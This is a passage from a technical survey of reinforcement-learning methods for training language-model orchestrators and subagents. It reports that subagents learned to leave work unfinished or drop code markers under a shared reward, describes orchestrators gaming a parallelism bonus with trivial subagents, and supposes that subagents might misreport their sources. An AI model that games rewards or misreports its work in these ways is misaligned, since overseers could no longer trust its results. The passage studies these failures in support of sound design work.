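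*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares training a single policy for all roles with training a separate policy for each role. The comparison covers 18 settings, which combine three workflows, two kinds of task (mathematics and programming), and three sizes of Qwen3 model (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters).

In the first workflow, a generator writes a solution and an evaluator accepts it or asks for a revision. In the second, the voting workflow, three solvers answer independently and an aggregator gives the final answer. In the third, an orchestrator writes a plan, three subagents attempt the problem, and a synthesizer combines their work. Parallel solvers or subagents always share one policy, so "separate" means one policy per role. Each policy is a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of trainable weights added to the frozen base model.

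Training uses GRPO with eight attempts per problem and a broadcast reward for the correctness of the final answer. The table gives each version's highest accuracy on mathematics, in percent, within 300 rounds of training. Each round collects attempts at 64 problems and updates the weights. The comparison is a single agent trained on the same problems.

| Workflow | Model size | Single agent, one answer | Single-agent model in every role | Separate policies | Shared policy |
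|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 0.6B | 31.4 | 32.8 | 39.5 | 29.5 |
| Generator and evaluator | 1.7B | 49.9 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 50.5 |
| Generator and evaluator | 4B | 66.6 | 71.9 | 75.2 | 65.8 |
| Voting | 0.6B | 31.4 | 32.1 | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| Voting | 1.7B | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 |
| Voting | 4B | 66.6 | 71.0 | 68.1 | 59.4 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 0.6B | 31.4 | 37.7 | 36.0 | 31.6 |
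| Orchestrator and subagents | 1.7B | 49.9 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 4B | 66.6 | 76.1 | 67.9 | 69.6 |

Separate policies reached the higher peak in 16 of the 18 comparisons across mathematics and programming. The exceptions were the 4B orchestrator on mathematics and the 4B generator and evaluator on programming, where the shared policy led by 7.8 points. However, comparing peaks favours runs that rise and then fall. At the last round for which both versions have mathematics scores, the shared policy was ahead in five of nine comparisons. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

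At 1.7B, the orchestrator and subagents with separate policies scored 55.5%, while the single agent scored 49.9% with one answer. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of joint training from the benefit of a longer process, since an orchestrated episode used about 12,400 tokens and a single answer about 3,300. A fairer baseline is the single-agent model used in every role of the same workflow without further training, which scored 58.5%. On mathematics, this baseline beat the jointly trained systems at every size, whether their policies were shared or separate. On programming, the jointly trained systems scored up to 1.6 points higher than the baseline at 0.6B but 6.4 to 8.7 points lower at 4B.

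The single-agent model also shares one set of weights among all the roles, although it was trained in only one of them. At 1.7B, the untrained model solved about a third of the problems in this workflow. Training it as a lone solver improved on that result, so the skill carried over well. Much of the improvement may have come from the subagents, whose job was similar to the one the model was trained for.

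Joint training looks better for the generator and evaluator, where separate policies beat the same-structure comparison at all three sizes on mathematics. But the generator could write at most 5,120 tokens per turn, so a second turn gave it more room. When the study replaced the trained 4B evaluator with a fixed rule that let the generator continue only after it hit the limit, accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 74.9%. The single agent reached 76.3% when it could write 15,360 tokens in one response. At 0.6B, accuracy was about 5 points higher with the trained evaluator than with the fixed rule, but in 344 of the 408 episodes that recovered from a wrong first attempt, the evaluator stated the correct answer before the generator did. The two roles had separate policies in that run, so one role can take on another's work even without shared weights.

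### Slow learning under sharing

In the voting workflow at 1.7B, separate policies reached 50.9% on mathematics after 190 rounds, when the shared policy was at 41.1%. The study traced much of the shared policy's lag to the averaging rule, which averages within each output first. The aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens, compared with 2,241 for the solvers. At different points in training, the aggregator supplied between 76% and 90% of the combined gradient length, and the three solvers, which did most of the mathematics, supplied the rest.

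The aggregator dominated about as much with separate policies, but its gradient then affected only its own adapter. With a shared policy, its gradient also moved the parameters the solvers used. The shared weights changed about 1.27 times as much per round as the faster of the two separate adapters, even though the solvers improved more slowly. On programming tasks, where solvers and aggregator wrote outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was between 15% and 33%, close to the 25% that equal contributions would give.

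The 4B orchestrator showed the same pattern on mathematics. The three subagents supplied 5% to 15% of the combined gradient length, although they wrote three of the five outputs in each episode. The first version of the study attributed the shared model's late decline in this setting to the subagents dominating the update because of their number, but measurements added in the revision contradict that explanation.

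To test whether output length caused the delay, the study trained another shared voting policy, this time multiplying each output's loss in proportion to the average output length for its role. This version reached 49.2% after 190 rounds, almost matching the separate policies. Its solvers closed a little over half of the accuracy gap early in training and 43% of it at the runs' peaks. The averaging rule therefore explains much of the delay, but not all of it.

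*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) found a different pattern early in training. It compared a shared adapter with separate adapters for a searcher and an answer generator, both based on Qwen3-8B. The shared adapter was slightly ahead at first, perhaps because each role benefited from the other's training, but the separate adapters later overtook it and finished ahead. The two studies' results broadly agree on which arrangement reaches higher accuracy but differ on which learns faster at the start. A difference in the length of the roles' outputs could explain this, but that is a guess.

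### Late decline with separate policies

In five of the nine mathematics runs with separate policies, accuracy fell after its peak by more than chance variation across the test problems would explain. It fell from 67.9% to 60.0% in 80 rounds for the 4B orchestrator and subagents, and from 50.9% to 40.7% in 110 rounds for voting at 1.7B. No programming run showed a significant decline within 300 rounds. Among the runs with a shared policy, only the 4B orchestrator declined significantly, by 2.6 points, but most of these runs ended too soon after their peak for a fair comparison.

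Parallel solvers produce more training data for their policy. In each round, three solvers make eight attempts at 64 problems, which gives 1,536 outputs. The program makes one update for every 512 outputs, so the solvers' policy gets three updates per round and the aggregator's gets one. The study changed one or more parts of the 1.7B voting run to find out what caused the decline:

| Version | What a solver's reward depends on | Updates to solvers' weights per round | Peak accuracy (round) | Change by the end (round) |
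|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | Final answer | 3 | 50.9 (190) | −10.2 (300) |
| Separate policies, individual rewards | Its own answer | 3 | 56.0 (190) | −8.3 (275) |
| Solvers only, no aggregator | Its own answer | 3 | 50.2 (170) | −7.4 (300) |
| Separate policies, merged updates | Final answer | 1 | 60.9 (470) | −2.0 (500) |
| Shared policy | Final answer | 4 | 48.6 (400) | −0.9 (450) |
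| Shared policy, adjusted for length | Final answer | 4 | 49.2 (190) | −14.5 (300) |

Rewarding each solver for its own answer raised the peak by 5.1 points but did not prevent the decline. Removing the aggregator didn't prevent it either, so the decline requires neither the broadcast reward nor the division into roles. Merging each round's three updates into one raised the peak by 10 points, and no decline appeared during that run's 500 rounds. However, the solvers' weights had received only 500 updates by the end of that run, fewer than the 570 they had received when the original run peaked. The study interprets merging the updates as delaying the decline and doesn't claim that it prevents it.

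The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because the shared policy went through 1,800 updates without a significant fall in accuracy. When the study adjusted that policy for length, it learned faster and then lost more accuracy than any other version. This suggests the original shared policy was stable partly because its solvers' gradient was weak. A developer who shares weights for stability and then corrects the imbalance between roles might lose that stability.

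The study trained each of these versions once. Its models had at most 4 billion parameters, used no tools, and learned through adapters, so the size of these effects could be quite different in a large web-research system.

### Wrong answers that earned a reward

The study also graded each subagent's own answer, which was not part of the broadcast reward. On average across the orchestrator workflow's mathematics checkpoints, 35.6% of rewarded subagent outputs were wrong. Many of these had hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Such unfinished outputs earned a reward 26.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the single agent, whose reward depended on its own answer.

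A broadcast reward therefore weakens the subagents' incentive to finish. In the 4B run with separate policies, the share of subagent outputs that hit the limit rose from 20% at round 100 to 62% at round 180. The subagents' accuracy fell from 56% to 34%, while the accuracy of the final answer fell only from 68% to 61%. By then, in 15.6% of episodes, the synthesizer gave the right answer even though no subagent had. An unfinished output may contain most of a correct derivation, so some of the subagents rewarded in these episodes had probably done useful work.

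In one programming run, the 0.6B subagents learned to leave out the marker that closes a block of code. A grader would have rejected their programs without it, but the synthesizer supplied the marker in its own answer, so the subagents were not penalized. Even with the formatting corrected, the subagents solved fewer problems than the single agent. In the orchestrator workflow on mathematics, subagents were on average 11.8 points less accurate than the single agent at a similar stage of training.

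The workflow made it unusually easy to compensate for a failed subagent, because all three subagents attempted the same problem. In the 4B system, the synthesizer repeated the subagents' most common answer in 519 of the 523 cases where there was a single most common answer and the synthesizer replied with only an answer. If five subagents each look up a different company, no majority can correct one that gets a year wrong. Subagents with distinct subgoals might therefore be rewarded less often for wrong answers, but each error would also be more likely to make the final result wrong. The study's accuracy figures don't establish how either kind of weight sharing would perform on such tasks.

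### Correlated errors and self-prediction

Sharing weights could also lead the orchestrator and its subagents to make the same mistakes. Suppose a subagent gets 20% of a set of founding dates wrong, and the orchestrator's check fails on 20% of the same set. If the failures are independent, both go wrong on 4% of the dates. If the same gaps in knowledge cause both, the figure could be as high as 20%, and the check would catch none of the subagent's errors. Separate training wouldn't necessarily remove this risk, because two copies of one pretrained model start with the same gaps.

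*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* counts the problems that some parallel solvers or subagents get right and others get wrong, then divides that count by the number expected if they succeeded independently. Correlated errors would push this ratio below 1. It averaged 1.04 on mathematics and between 1.15 and 1.26 on programming, so the instances disagreed slightly more often than expected under independence.

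That is weak evidence against correlated errors. The expected number already accounts for how often the system solves each problem, so a gap in knowledge that makes every instance fail on the same problem doesn't lower the ratio. The measurement also concerns instances of one role, which share a policy in both arrangements, and the averages combine the two arrangements. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether an orchestrator overlooks more errors from subagents that share its weights.

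Shared weights might also help an orchestrator predict what its subagents can do. A classical manager has to learn this about its worker from experience, and that knowledge becomes outdated as the worker improves. An orchestrator with the same weights as its subagents might be able to judge which instructions they would misunderstand, since it would probably misunderstand them too. Its judgment could also stay current, because every update changes both roles. But training a model to do a task better doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting whether it will succeed.

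This advantage is conjecture too, but a developer could test it. The orchestrator would estimate each subagent's chance of success before delegating, once with subagents that share its weights and once with subagents from another model of similar accuracy. If sharing weights helps, the estimates should be closer to the actual results for the subagents that share them. Repeating the test during training would show whether the estimates stay accurate as the subagents change.

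## What does the orchestrator see, and what is it rewarded for?

A classical manager usually observes the environment's state directly. HIRO's manager observes it every few steps, and in the options framework the upper level observes the state in which an option ended. If a worker stops in the wrong room of a maze, the manager's next input contains the worker's actual coordinates, which the worker can change only by moving.

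An orchestrator relies mostly on what its subagents write. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which describes a method for training orchestrators, defines the orchestrator's state as a summary of its own past decisions and the results returned by completed subagents. After delegating, the orchestrator gets no feedback until the subagent submits its result, often dozens of steps later.

### Reports and states

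A classical observation is normally a fixed function of the state, o = f(s). The function can be coarse, as when a feudal manager sees only which quarter of the maze the agent is in, but it gives the same output for the same state. A report is a sample from the subagent's own policy:

report ~ π_sub(text | everything in the subagent's context)

Two subagents that read the same pages can therefore write different reports, and two that found different things can write the same one.

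Suppose a subagent finds 1987 on a company's website and 2004 in a register, discards the second year as irrelevant, and reports only 1987. The orchestrator sees no conflict and moves on to the next company. If it had seen both years, it might have requested another search to check for a merger. The subagent could also report that two sources agree when it opened only one.

The wording of a report is evidence about the result, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose a subagent finds the right year 70% of the time. It writes "confirmed by two sources" in 90% of its correct reports and 60% of its incorrect ones. When the orchestrator reads that phrase, the probability that the year is right is

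0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78

The confirmation raised it by only 8 percentage points. If the orchestrator treats the year as settled, it will skip a check it needed. If the subagents are frozen, these rates stay the same for a given kind of request, so the orchestrator can learn from the outcome reward how much to trust such a phrase. The rates can change if the subagents are also learning.

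Dayan and Hinton's information hiding also keeps details from the manager, but in the maze the manager can still check against the environment whether the worker obeyed. An orchestrator may have to rely on the worker's report to know even whether it followed instructions.

Late feedback has a drawback too, because the upper level can't intervene while a subtask is running. Sutton and colleagues show that an upper level can do better by interrupting an option when another has become more valuable. To do this, it has to see the state while the option is running. An orchestrator that receives only one message, at the end, can't stop a subagent that is researching the wrong firm.

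Some orchestrators can inspect more than the report a subagent returns. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a system that analysed 24 hours of video-game footage. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one per video, and each subagent saved its findings to a file and returned a summary. The orchestrator read all 32 files, then started nine more subagents to cut short clips at the times listed there. The files gave it more detail than the summaries, but the subagents had written both. If a file listed a wrong time, the resulting clip would play normally but show the wrong scene.

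If every subagent returned its whole transcript, the orchestrator's context would soon fill up. The Kimi Team therefore has subagents return only the outputs relevant to the task, and presents this as an advantage over methods that delete or compress an agent's history once it gets too long. This design leaves the choice of what is relevant partly to the subagent.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* uses feedback from subagents to supervise individual delegation decisions, alongside the reward for the whole task. This gives the orchestrator an earlier and more specific signal than the final grade. But if a subagent reports success on a subtask it got wrong, the error can affect the training signal as well as the episode.

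### Choosing how many subagents to start

A classical manager typically directs one worker at a time. The manager in Ahilan and Dayan's system directs several at once, but their number is fixed. An orchestrator often decides during the episode how many subagents to start, when to start them, and which to run at the same time. Zhang's survey divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. In the survey's pool of papers up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop.

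*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) shows how much delegation can vary within one project. An orchestrator had to prove the twelve problems of a mathematics competition in Rocq, a program that checks proofs. It began with four teams working in parallel, each on three problems, and they solved seven problems in 5.2 hours. It then started subagents for narrower jobs, such as proving a single lemma or repairing an error, which brought the total number of subagents to 141.

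The later subagents were less productive. At least 82 of them worked on one unsolved problem and 91 on another, so some must have worked on both. Many tried to overcome the same central difficulty without a new approach. Unreliable reports were not the obstacle, because the orchestrator could use Rocq to check exactly whether a proof was valid. Although the experiment did not train the orchestrator, it illustrates that an orchestrator may have to decide whether another worker would add anything, which classical managers rarely have to do.

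An orchestrator that runs subagents in parallel also has to write their instructions before reading any results. If it researches five companies one after another, it may learn from the second report that the third company is the same firm under an older name, and skip that search. If it starts all five subagents at once, it runs the duplicate search anyway. As Zhang notes, the episode also can't finish until the slowest subagent does.

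Theorems about options assume that one option runs at a time, but an orchestrator can run several subtasks in parallel. The theorems therefore cover less of the orchestrator's problem than the similar diagrams suggest. A designer could define "research these five companies in parallel" as a single option, but the number of options would grow because each combination of subtasks would need its own.

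### How the Kimi Team trained its orchestrator

The most detailed public account of training an orchestrator at large scale is about Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in January 2026. The Kimi Team calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. The orchestrator has ordinary tools for searching, browsing and running code, plus two for delegation. One creates a subagent with a name and a role description, and the other assigns the subagent a task and eventually returns a single message to the orchestrator.

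Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are frozen checkpoints saved partway through the model's earlier training. The training program treats their outputs as observations and excludes those tokens from the update. For each problem, it samples several attempts and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, as in GRPO, but it omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is credit assignment, since whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents worked correctly. The second is that training both levels together can be unstable. Both reasons are sensible, and the evidence on broadcast rewards and late declines in accuracy partly supports them. But the main results include no version with jointly trained subagents, so they don't show whether freezing helped or hurt. Hong and colleagues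 found that training the subagent helped in their own smaller system.

The team did change the lower level while training the orchestrator, starting with small subagents to save computation and later moving to larger ones. An orchestrator that had learned to give weak subagents small tasks might then have had to relearn how much work to give each one. Unlike the lower level in HIRO, though, the subagents change only when the developer chooses.

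The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first part of the reward rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. The second depends on the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents finish. The last, r_perf, scores the solution to the whole task.

The reward for starting subagents addresses serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Early in training, it may delegate so poorly that working alone earns more reward. If it then stops delegating, training can't improve its delegation, even if delegating well would earn more reward than working alone.

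However, an orchestrator can also earn this reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism and added the finish reward to prevent it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

The table illustrates the formula with invented numbers. In this example, r_parallel is 1 if the orchestrator starts at least three subagents and 0 otherwise, and both weights begin at 0.2.

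| What the orchestrator does | Chance of solving the task | Share of subtasks finished | Expected reward early on | Expected reward once the weights are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | None assigned | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Splits the task badly | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Splits the task well | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Works alone and starts three subagents on trivial subtasks | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

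An orchestrator that can only split tasks badly would learn to work alone if it didn't receive the two extra rewards. They let it get more reward by splitting tasks, which gives it a chance to learn to split them well. If it never improves, working alone becomes the better choice again as the weights on the extra rewards fall.

The last row shows a gap in this defence. The finish reward discourages subtasks that the subagents can't complete, but trivial subtasks are easy to complete, and in this example they earn more than a genuine but clumsy split. Gandhi and colleagues' delegation bonus left a similar gap. Once λ₁ and λ₂ reach zero, trivial subagents no longer add to the three-part reward, but they don't reduce it either.

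How well the finish reward works also depends on what counts as finished. The Kimi Team's explanation of the reward refers to the "successful completion of assigned subtasks" but doesn't say how to test for it. One test could be whether the subagent returned a message before it ran out of steps. A program can check that exactly, but a subagent that confidently reported the date of a merger would pass whether or not the date was right. A language model could instead judge whether the subagent did what it was asked, but that would bring back the problem of satisfying the judge. The first test would mainly show that the subtasks were small enough to complete, while the second would also give some evidence of quality, to the extent that the judge is accurate.

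The choice of training tasks also helps prevent serial collapse. The Kimi Team created prompts that call for searching many independent sources, or for following several lines of reasoning before combining them. It added tasks such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to complete these tasks within its limits on steps and tool calls, so parallel work is more likely to succeed, even though the prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel.

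### Counting critical steps

The limit on an episode's length also favours parallel work. The Kimi Team counts critical steps, which measure the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. It divides the episode into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents, and the stage ends when the slowest of them is done:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

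Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which run in parallel and need 10, 4 and 6 steps. It then takes one more step alone to write the answer. Only the longest subagent counts, so the first stage is 1 + 10 = 11 steps and the second is 1, for a total of 12. In sequence, the same work would take 1 + 10 + 4 + 6 + 1 = 22 steps.

The measure rewards an even division of work. If the orchestrator split the 10-step subtask into two of 5 steps, the longest-running subagent would take 6 steps, and the total would fall from 12 to 8. Splitting the 4-step subtask would leave the total at 12, because the orchestrator would still have to wait for the 10-step subtask.

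The measure also fails to penalize some wasted work. Ten more subagents that each spend 2 steps on something useless would raise the total work from 22 steps to 42, but the critical steps would stay at 12. The Kimi Team correctly points out that excessive subtasks bring little benefit under this measure, but they also carry no penalty as long as they finish before the slowest subagent. A developer who also cares about cost has to measure it separately. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, reports the money spent alongside accuracy and the time saved through parallelism.

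Each training episode has a limit on critical steps. The Kimi Team phases out λ₁ and λ₂ but doesn't describe phasing out this limit. So even when the reward depends only on the result, an orchestrator that works in parallel can do more before it runs out of steps. This pressure to work in parallel is easier to defend than a reward for starting subagents, because users benefit from shorter waits, but it still means the final policy isn't optimised for accuracy alone.

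### Results and later disclosures

The Kimi Team reports that the swarm raised the item-level F1 score on WideSearch to 79.0%, from 72.8% for K2.5 working alone. (The results table gives the lower figure as 72.7%.) The swarm also reached target scores faster. Its speedup grew from about threefold at a target F1 of 30% to 4.5-fold at 70%, because the single agent's time rose steeply with the target while the swarm's rose much less.

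On BrowseComp, a set of research questions that require extensive browsing, the swarm scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. Much of that gap may come from the single agent's limited context. When it was allowed to discard its history on reaching a length limit, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm's largest relative gain over the single agent, from 41.6% to 58.3%, was on Moonshot's internal benchmark, whose tasks the team designed to favor parallel work.

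The published results compare the trained swarm with single agents, but not with the same swarm using an orchestrator from before this training. They therefore can't separate the effect of PARL from the effect of many contexts and more total computation. On BrowseComp, for example, the orchestrator could take 15 steps, and each subagent could take another 100. The Kimi Team also reports that parallelism and accuracy both rose during training. The rise in parallelism is weak evidence that the orchestrator had learned that parallelism helps, since the reward directly encouraged it during at least part of that time.

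Moonshot has since said more about the size of its swarms than about their training. In April 2026 it released Kimi K2.6, which can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps per task. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* attributes to PARL K2.6's move from single tasks to collaborative work, and lists the main agent's share as 15 steps. The company's undated help page, *Agent Swarm*, describes a swarm that now runs on Kimi K3 but still has frozen subagents and the same three-part reward. It adds that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

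The help page also lists BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, far below those in the K2.5 report. It doesn't name the model or the test conditions, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be used to infer a trend.

It is less clear whether Moonshot trained K3 itself this way. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions an analysis of gravitational waves that used more than 20 subagents at once, but doesn't explain how the model learned to direct them. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), refers to reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, which may or may not include orchestration. The help page may be repeating a description written for an earlier model.

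### Paying the manager for the worker's success

Classical researchers also found reasons to reward the upper level for more than the final result. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* adds the worker's expected return to the manager's objective:

manager's objective = expected return on the task + λ × worker's expected return for reaching subgoals

The second term rewards the manager for choosing subgoals within the worker's ability. Without it, the manager can keep choosing positions that the worker can't reach, as long as the attempts happen to help with the task. The worker then fails constantly and gets little useful practice. In tests on simulated robots and traffic control, adding the term improved both final performance and the speed of learning. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (2021) also rewards the manager for the worker's success.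 Its manager turns written game instructions into subgoals for the worker.

The finish reward in PARL serves much the same purpose. Before the final grade provides a clear signal, it encourages the orchestrator to assign subtasks that the subagents can complete. The delegation bonus in Recursive Agent Optimization is another version of the idea.

This similarity doesn't depend on what the worker could do before training, because a manager can set impossible subgoals for a skilled, frozen worker as easily as for an untrained one. In both kinds of system, the upper level may also set subgoals that are too easy. A HIRO-style manager could set the robot a subgoal of staying where it is, and the worker would earn its maximum reward for doing nothing. In both cases, the reward for the whole task has to outweigh the incentive to set easy subgoals.

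The main difference is that the measurement is exact for the robot but may not be for a subagent. Moonshot also reduces the weight of its extra rewards to zero. This is a sensible precaution when the measurement is unreliable, because once the weight is zero, exploiting the measurement no longer earns any reward.

### When the hierarchy collapses

Serial collapse closely resembles a problem in classical hierarchical reinforcement learning, where options trained only to maximize the task's return often degenerate. Either each option lasts a single step, so the upper level makes every decision, or one option performs the whole task.

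The single-step form follows from option-critic's comparison between continuing an option and choosing again:

advantage of continuing = Q(s′, ω) − V(s′)

Suppose three options are worth 5, 4.9 and 4 in some state, and the upper level nearly always picks the best one, so V is about 5. Continuing then has an advantage of about 0 for the first option, −0.1 for the second and −1 for the third. None is clearly positive, so the updates mostly make options more likely to end. Harb and colleagues proposed a deliberation cost to fix this. A cost of 0.2 raises these advantages to about 0.2, 0.1 and −0.8, so the updates make only the third option more likely to end.

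A single option can take over when its policy is flexible enough to handle the whole task. If it improves slightly faster than the others at first, the upper level chooses it more often, so it gets more training and improves further, while the others rarely run and learn little.

Moonshot AI describes serial collapse in two ways. In the K2.5 report, the orchestrator does everything itself, like an upper level whose options last one step. In the company's help page, the orchestrator hands everything to one subagent, like an agent with a single option. Neither arrangement divides the work, but either will earn at least as much outcome reward as a real division would if it solves the task at least as well.

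Other language-model systems fail in similar ways. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports that a base model trained with reinforcement learning, without first training on examples of orchestration, can drift toward avoiding tools and answering directly. Early on, the model often writes calls that the program can't parse or run, so most attempts to delegate earn no reward, while a direct answer is sometimes right. The paper's remedy is to train the model on examples first, including some that show recovery from errors. Formatting problems also seem to explain why the smaller pair of models in Wan and colleagues' experiment stopped dividing the work.

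These failures have different immediate causes, so their remedies differ. Option-critic can lose its hierarchy even when its options work well, while a base model may avoid delegating because it can't yet write a valid call. Rewarding that model for delegating does little good if every call fails.

Even so, the classical precedent applies better here than it did to the earlier premises. The argument depends only on an upper level that can bypass the division of labour and a reward that doesn't favour keeping it, not on numeric subgoals, unskilled workers or separate weights. The literature on degenerate options can therefore be used to predict that an orchestrator trained on outcomes alone may stop delegating. That literature is less helpful for deciding how large the bonus should be or how fast to phase it out, and it covers little about the problem of running too many workers in parallel.

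### The value of starting a subagent

All these extra payments stand in for something that the developer would rather measure directly: how much starting a subagent at a given moment changes the chance of success. In the notation of expected reward, this is

E[R | history, start a subagent] − E[R | history, don't start one]

Zhang argues that an analyst can't identify this difference from ordinary episodes without strong assumptions, unless both choices occur after the same history. If the orchestrator starts a subagent, the episode contains the subagent's search and report, but not what would have happened without it.

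Comparing all episodes with and without delegation can give the wrong answer. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Kind of question | Success without a subagent | Success with a subagent | How often the orchestrator delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 80% |

Delegation helps with both easy and hard questions. But the orchestrator delegates mainly on hard ones, so its delegated episodes succeed 46% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. An analyst who looked only at these totals would conclude that delegation does harm.

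In a small maze, an agent passes through the same square many times and can try each direction from it, but an orchestrator's history almost never repeats exactly after the first few steps. GRPO helps with the first decision because every attempt starts from the same question, so the rewards of attempts that delegate immediately can be compared fairly with the rewards of those that don't. Later decisions follow different histories, which makes the comparison less fair.

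Zhang's observation is informal, and it doesn't rule out an orchestrator learning when to delegate. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE don't require the value of each alternative. As long as the orchestrator sometimes makes each choice, the updates average out in the right direction over many episodes, although a single final reward makes them noisy. The more serious problem is serial collapse, where the orchestrator almost never delegates and so has hardly any delegated episodes to learn from. A temporary reward for starting subagents can then help, even though it doesn't depend on whether a particular subagent was useful.

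A developer can create the missing comparison by returning to one point in an episode and trying both choices, as Liu and colleagues do for their orchestrator's decisions. This takes a lot of compute. Ten decisions, with two alternatives each and four continuations per alternative, require 80 continuations. If each covers half an episode on average, they use as much compute as 40 full episodes. Four continuations per alternative are also too few for a precise estimate. On the hard questions above, the true difference is 20 percentage points, but the standard error would be about 32 points.

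SHARP's method of removing a subagent from a finished episode takes less compute, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the orchestrator had never started the subagent. The orchestrator might have searched for the year itself, and a finished episode has no record of that search.

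## Which classical results carry over?

The five questions work best when applied to one claim at a time. Klissarov and colleagues treat exploration, credit assignment and transfer between tasks as separate benefits of hierarchy, and each benefit depends on different conditions. Anyone citing "hierarchical reinforcement learning" therefore has to specify which claim they are borrowing. The four claims examined here concern credit assignment, exploration, the worker's incentives and the reuse of old experience.

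### Credit is easier to assign by segments

If a long episode divides into segments, each with its own subgoal, the learner can first estimate which segments helped and then which steps within each segment helped. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models.

Their agent is a single model that writes KEEP or SWITCH, a subgoal, and an action at every turn. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. The turns under one subgoal form a segment. Each subgoal is an option in the sense of Sutton and colleagues, except that the model composes it as text instead of picking it from a fixed list.

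Training relies on two learned value estimates. V_high(s) is the expected return when the agent is about to write a new subgoal in state s. V_low(s, g) is the expected return when it carries on under subgoal g. Without discounting, and looking only one segment ahead, the advantages are

subgoal: reward during its segment + V_high(next boundary) − V_high(start of segment)

action: reward from that turn to the end of the segment + V_high(next boundary) − V_low(s, g)

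switching: (1 − β) × (V_high(s) − V_low(s, old g))

keeping: −β × (V_high(s) − V_low(s, old g))

where β is the probability of switching.

Suppose the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, success gives a reward of 1, and V_high starts at 0.5. The agent writes "find a cup" and finds one, which raises V_high to 0.7. It then writes "put the cup in the cabinet" without first cleaning the cup, and fails. The first subgoal has an advantage of +0.2 and the second has −0.7. An action in the first segment, taken when V_low was 0.5, also has an advantage of +0.2. Basic GRPO would give every token in this failed episode the same advantage.

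When the full method scores subgoals, it also counts what follows the next boundary, weighted by 0.95. That would lower the first subgoal's score to about −0.47. Credit for actions still stops at the boundary. Peng and colleagues prove that the action advantages vary no more than they would under a method that ignores subgoals, but the proof assumes exact value estimates and doesn't cover learned ones.

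The agent gets no reward for reaching a subgoal. The environment gives a reward of 10 for a completed task, and Peng and colleagues add a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formatted turn. They also add a small penalty for each KEEP so that the agent doesn't hold one subgoal for the whole episode. The method therefore needs only the usual rewards and value estimates and a record of where segments begin and end. It doesn't need a distance between texts, separate weights or an untrained worker.

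With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HiPER solved 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld and 83.3% in WebShop. The best earlier method, GiGPO, which compares individual steps across attempts as well as whole episodes, solved 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER leads by 6.6 and 8.1 percentage points, although the abstract of *HiPER* gives the second figure as 8.3.

Some of the gain comes from the prompt that asks for subgoals. Peng and colleagues separated the prompt's effect from the rest of the gain on ALFWorld with a 1.5B model. PPO in the table is a standard method that uses one learned value estimate.

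| Training method | Success with an ordinary prompt | Success with the subgoal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | Not applicable | 95.3 |
| HiPER without the KEEP penalty | Not applicable | 76.6 |

Without the KEEP penalty, HiPER scored below PPO with the same prompt, so crediting segments separately was not enough to produce the gain. The ranking may also depend on the setting. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on ALFWorld with a 3B model, where GiGPO reached 93.8% and HiPER 88.3%. The comparison used training settings taken from GiGPO, which may have favoured GiGPO.

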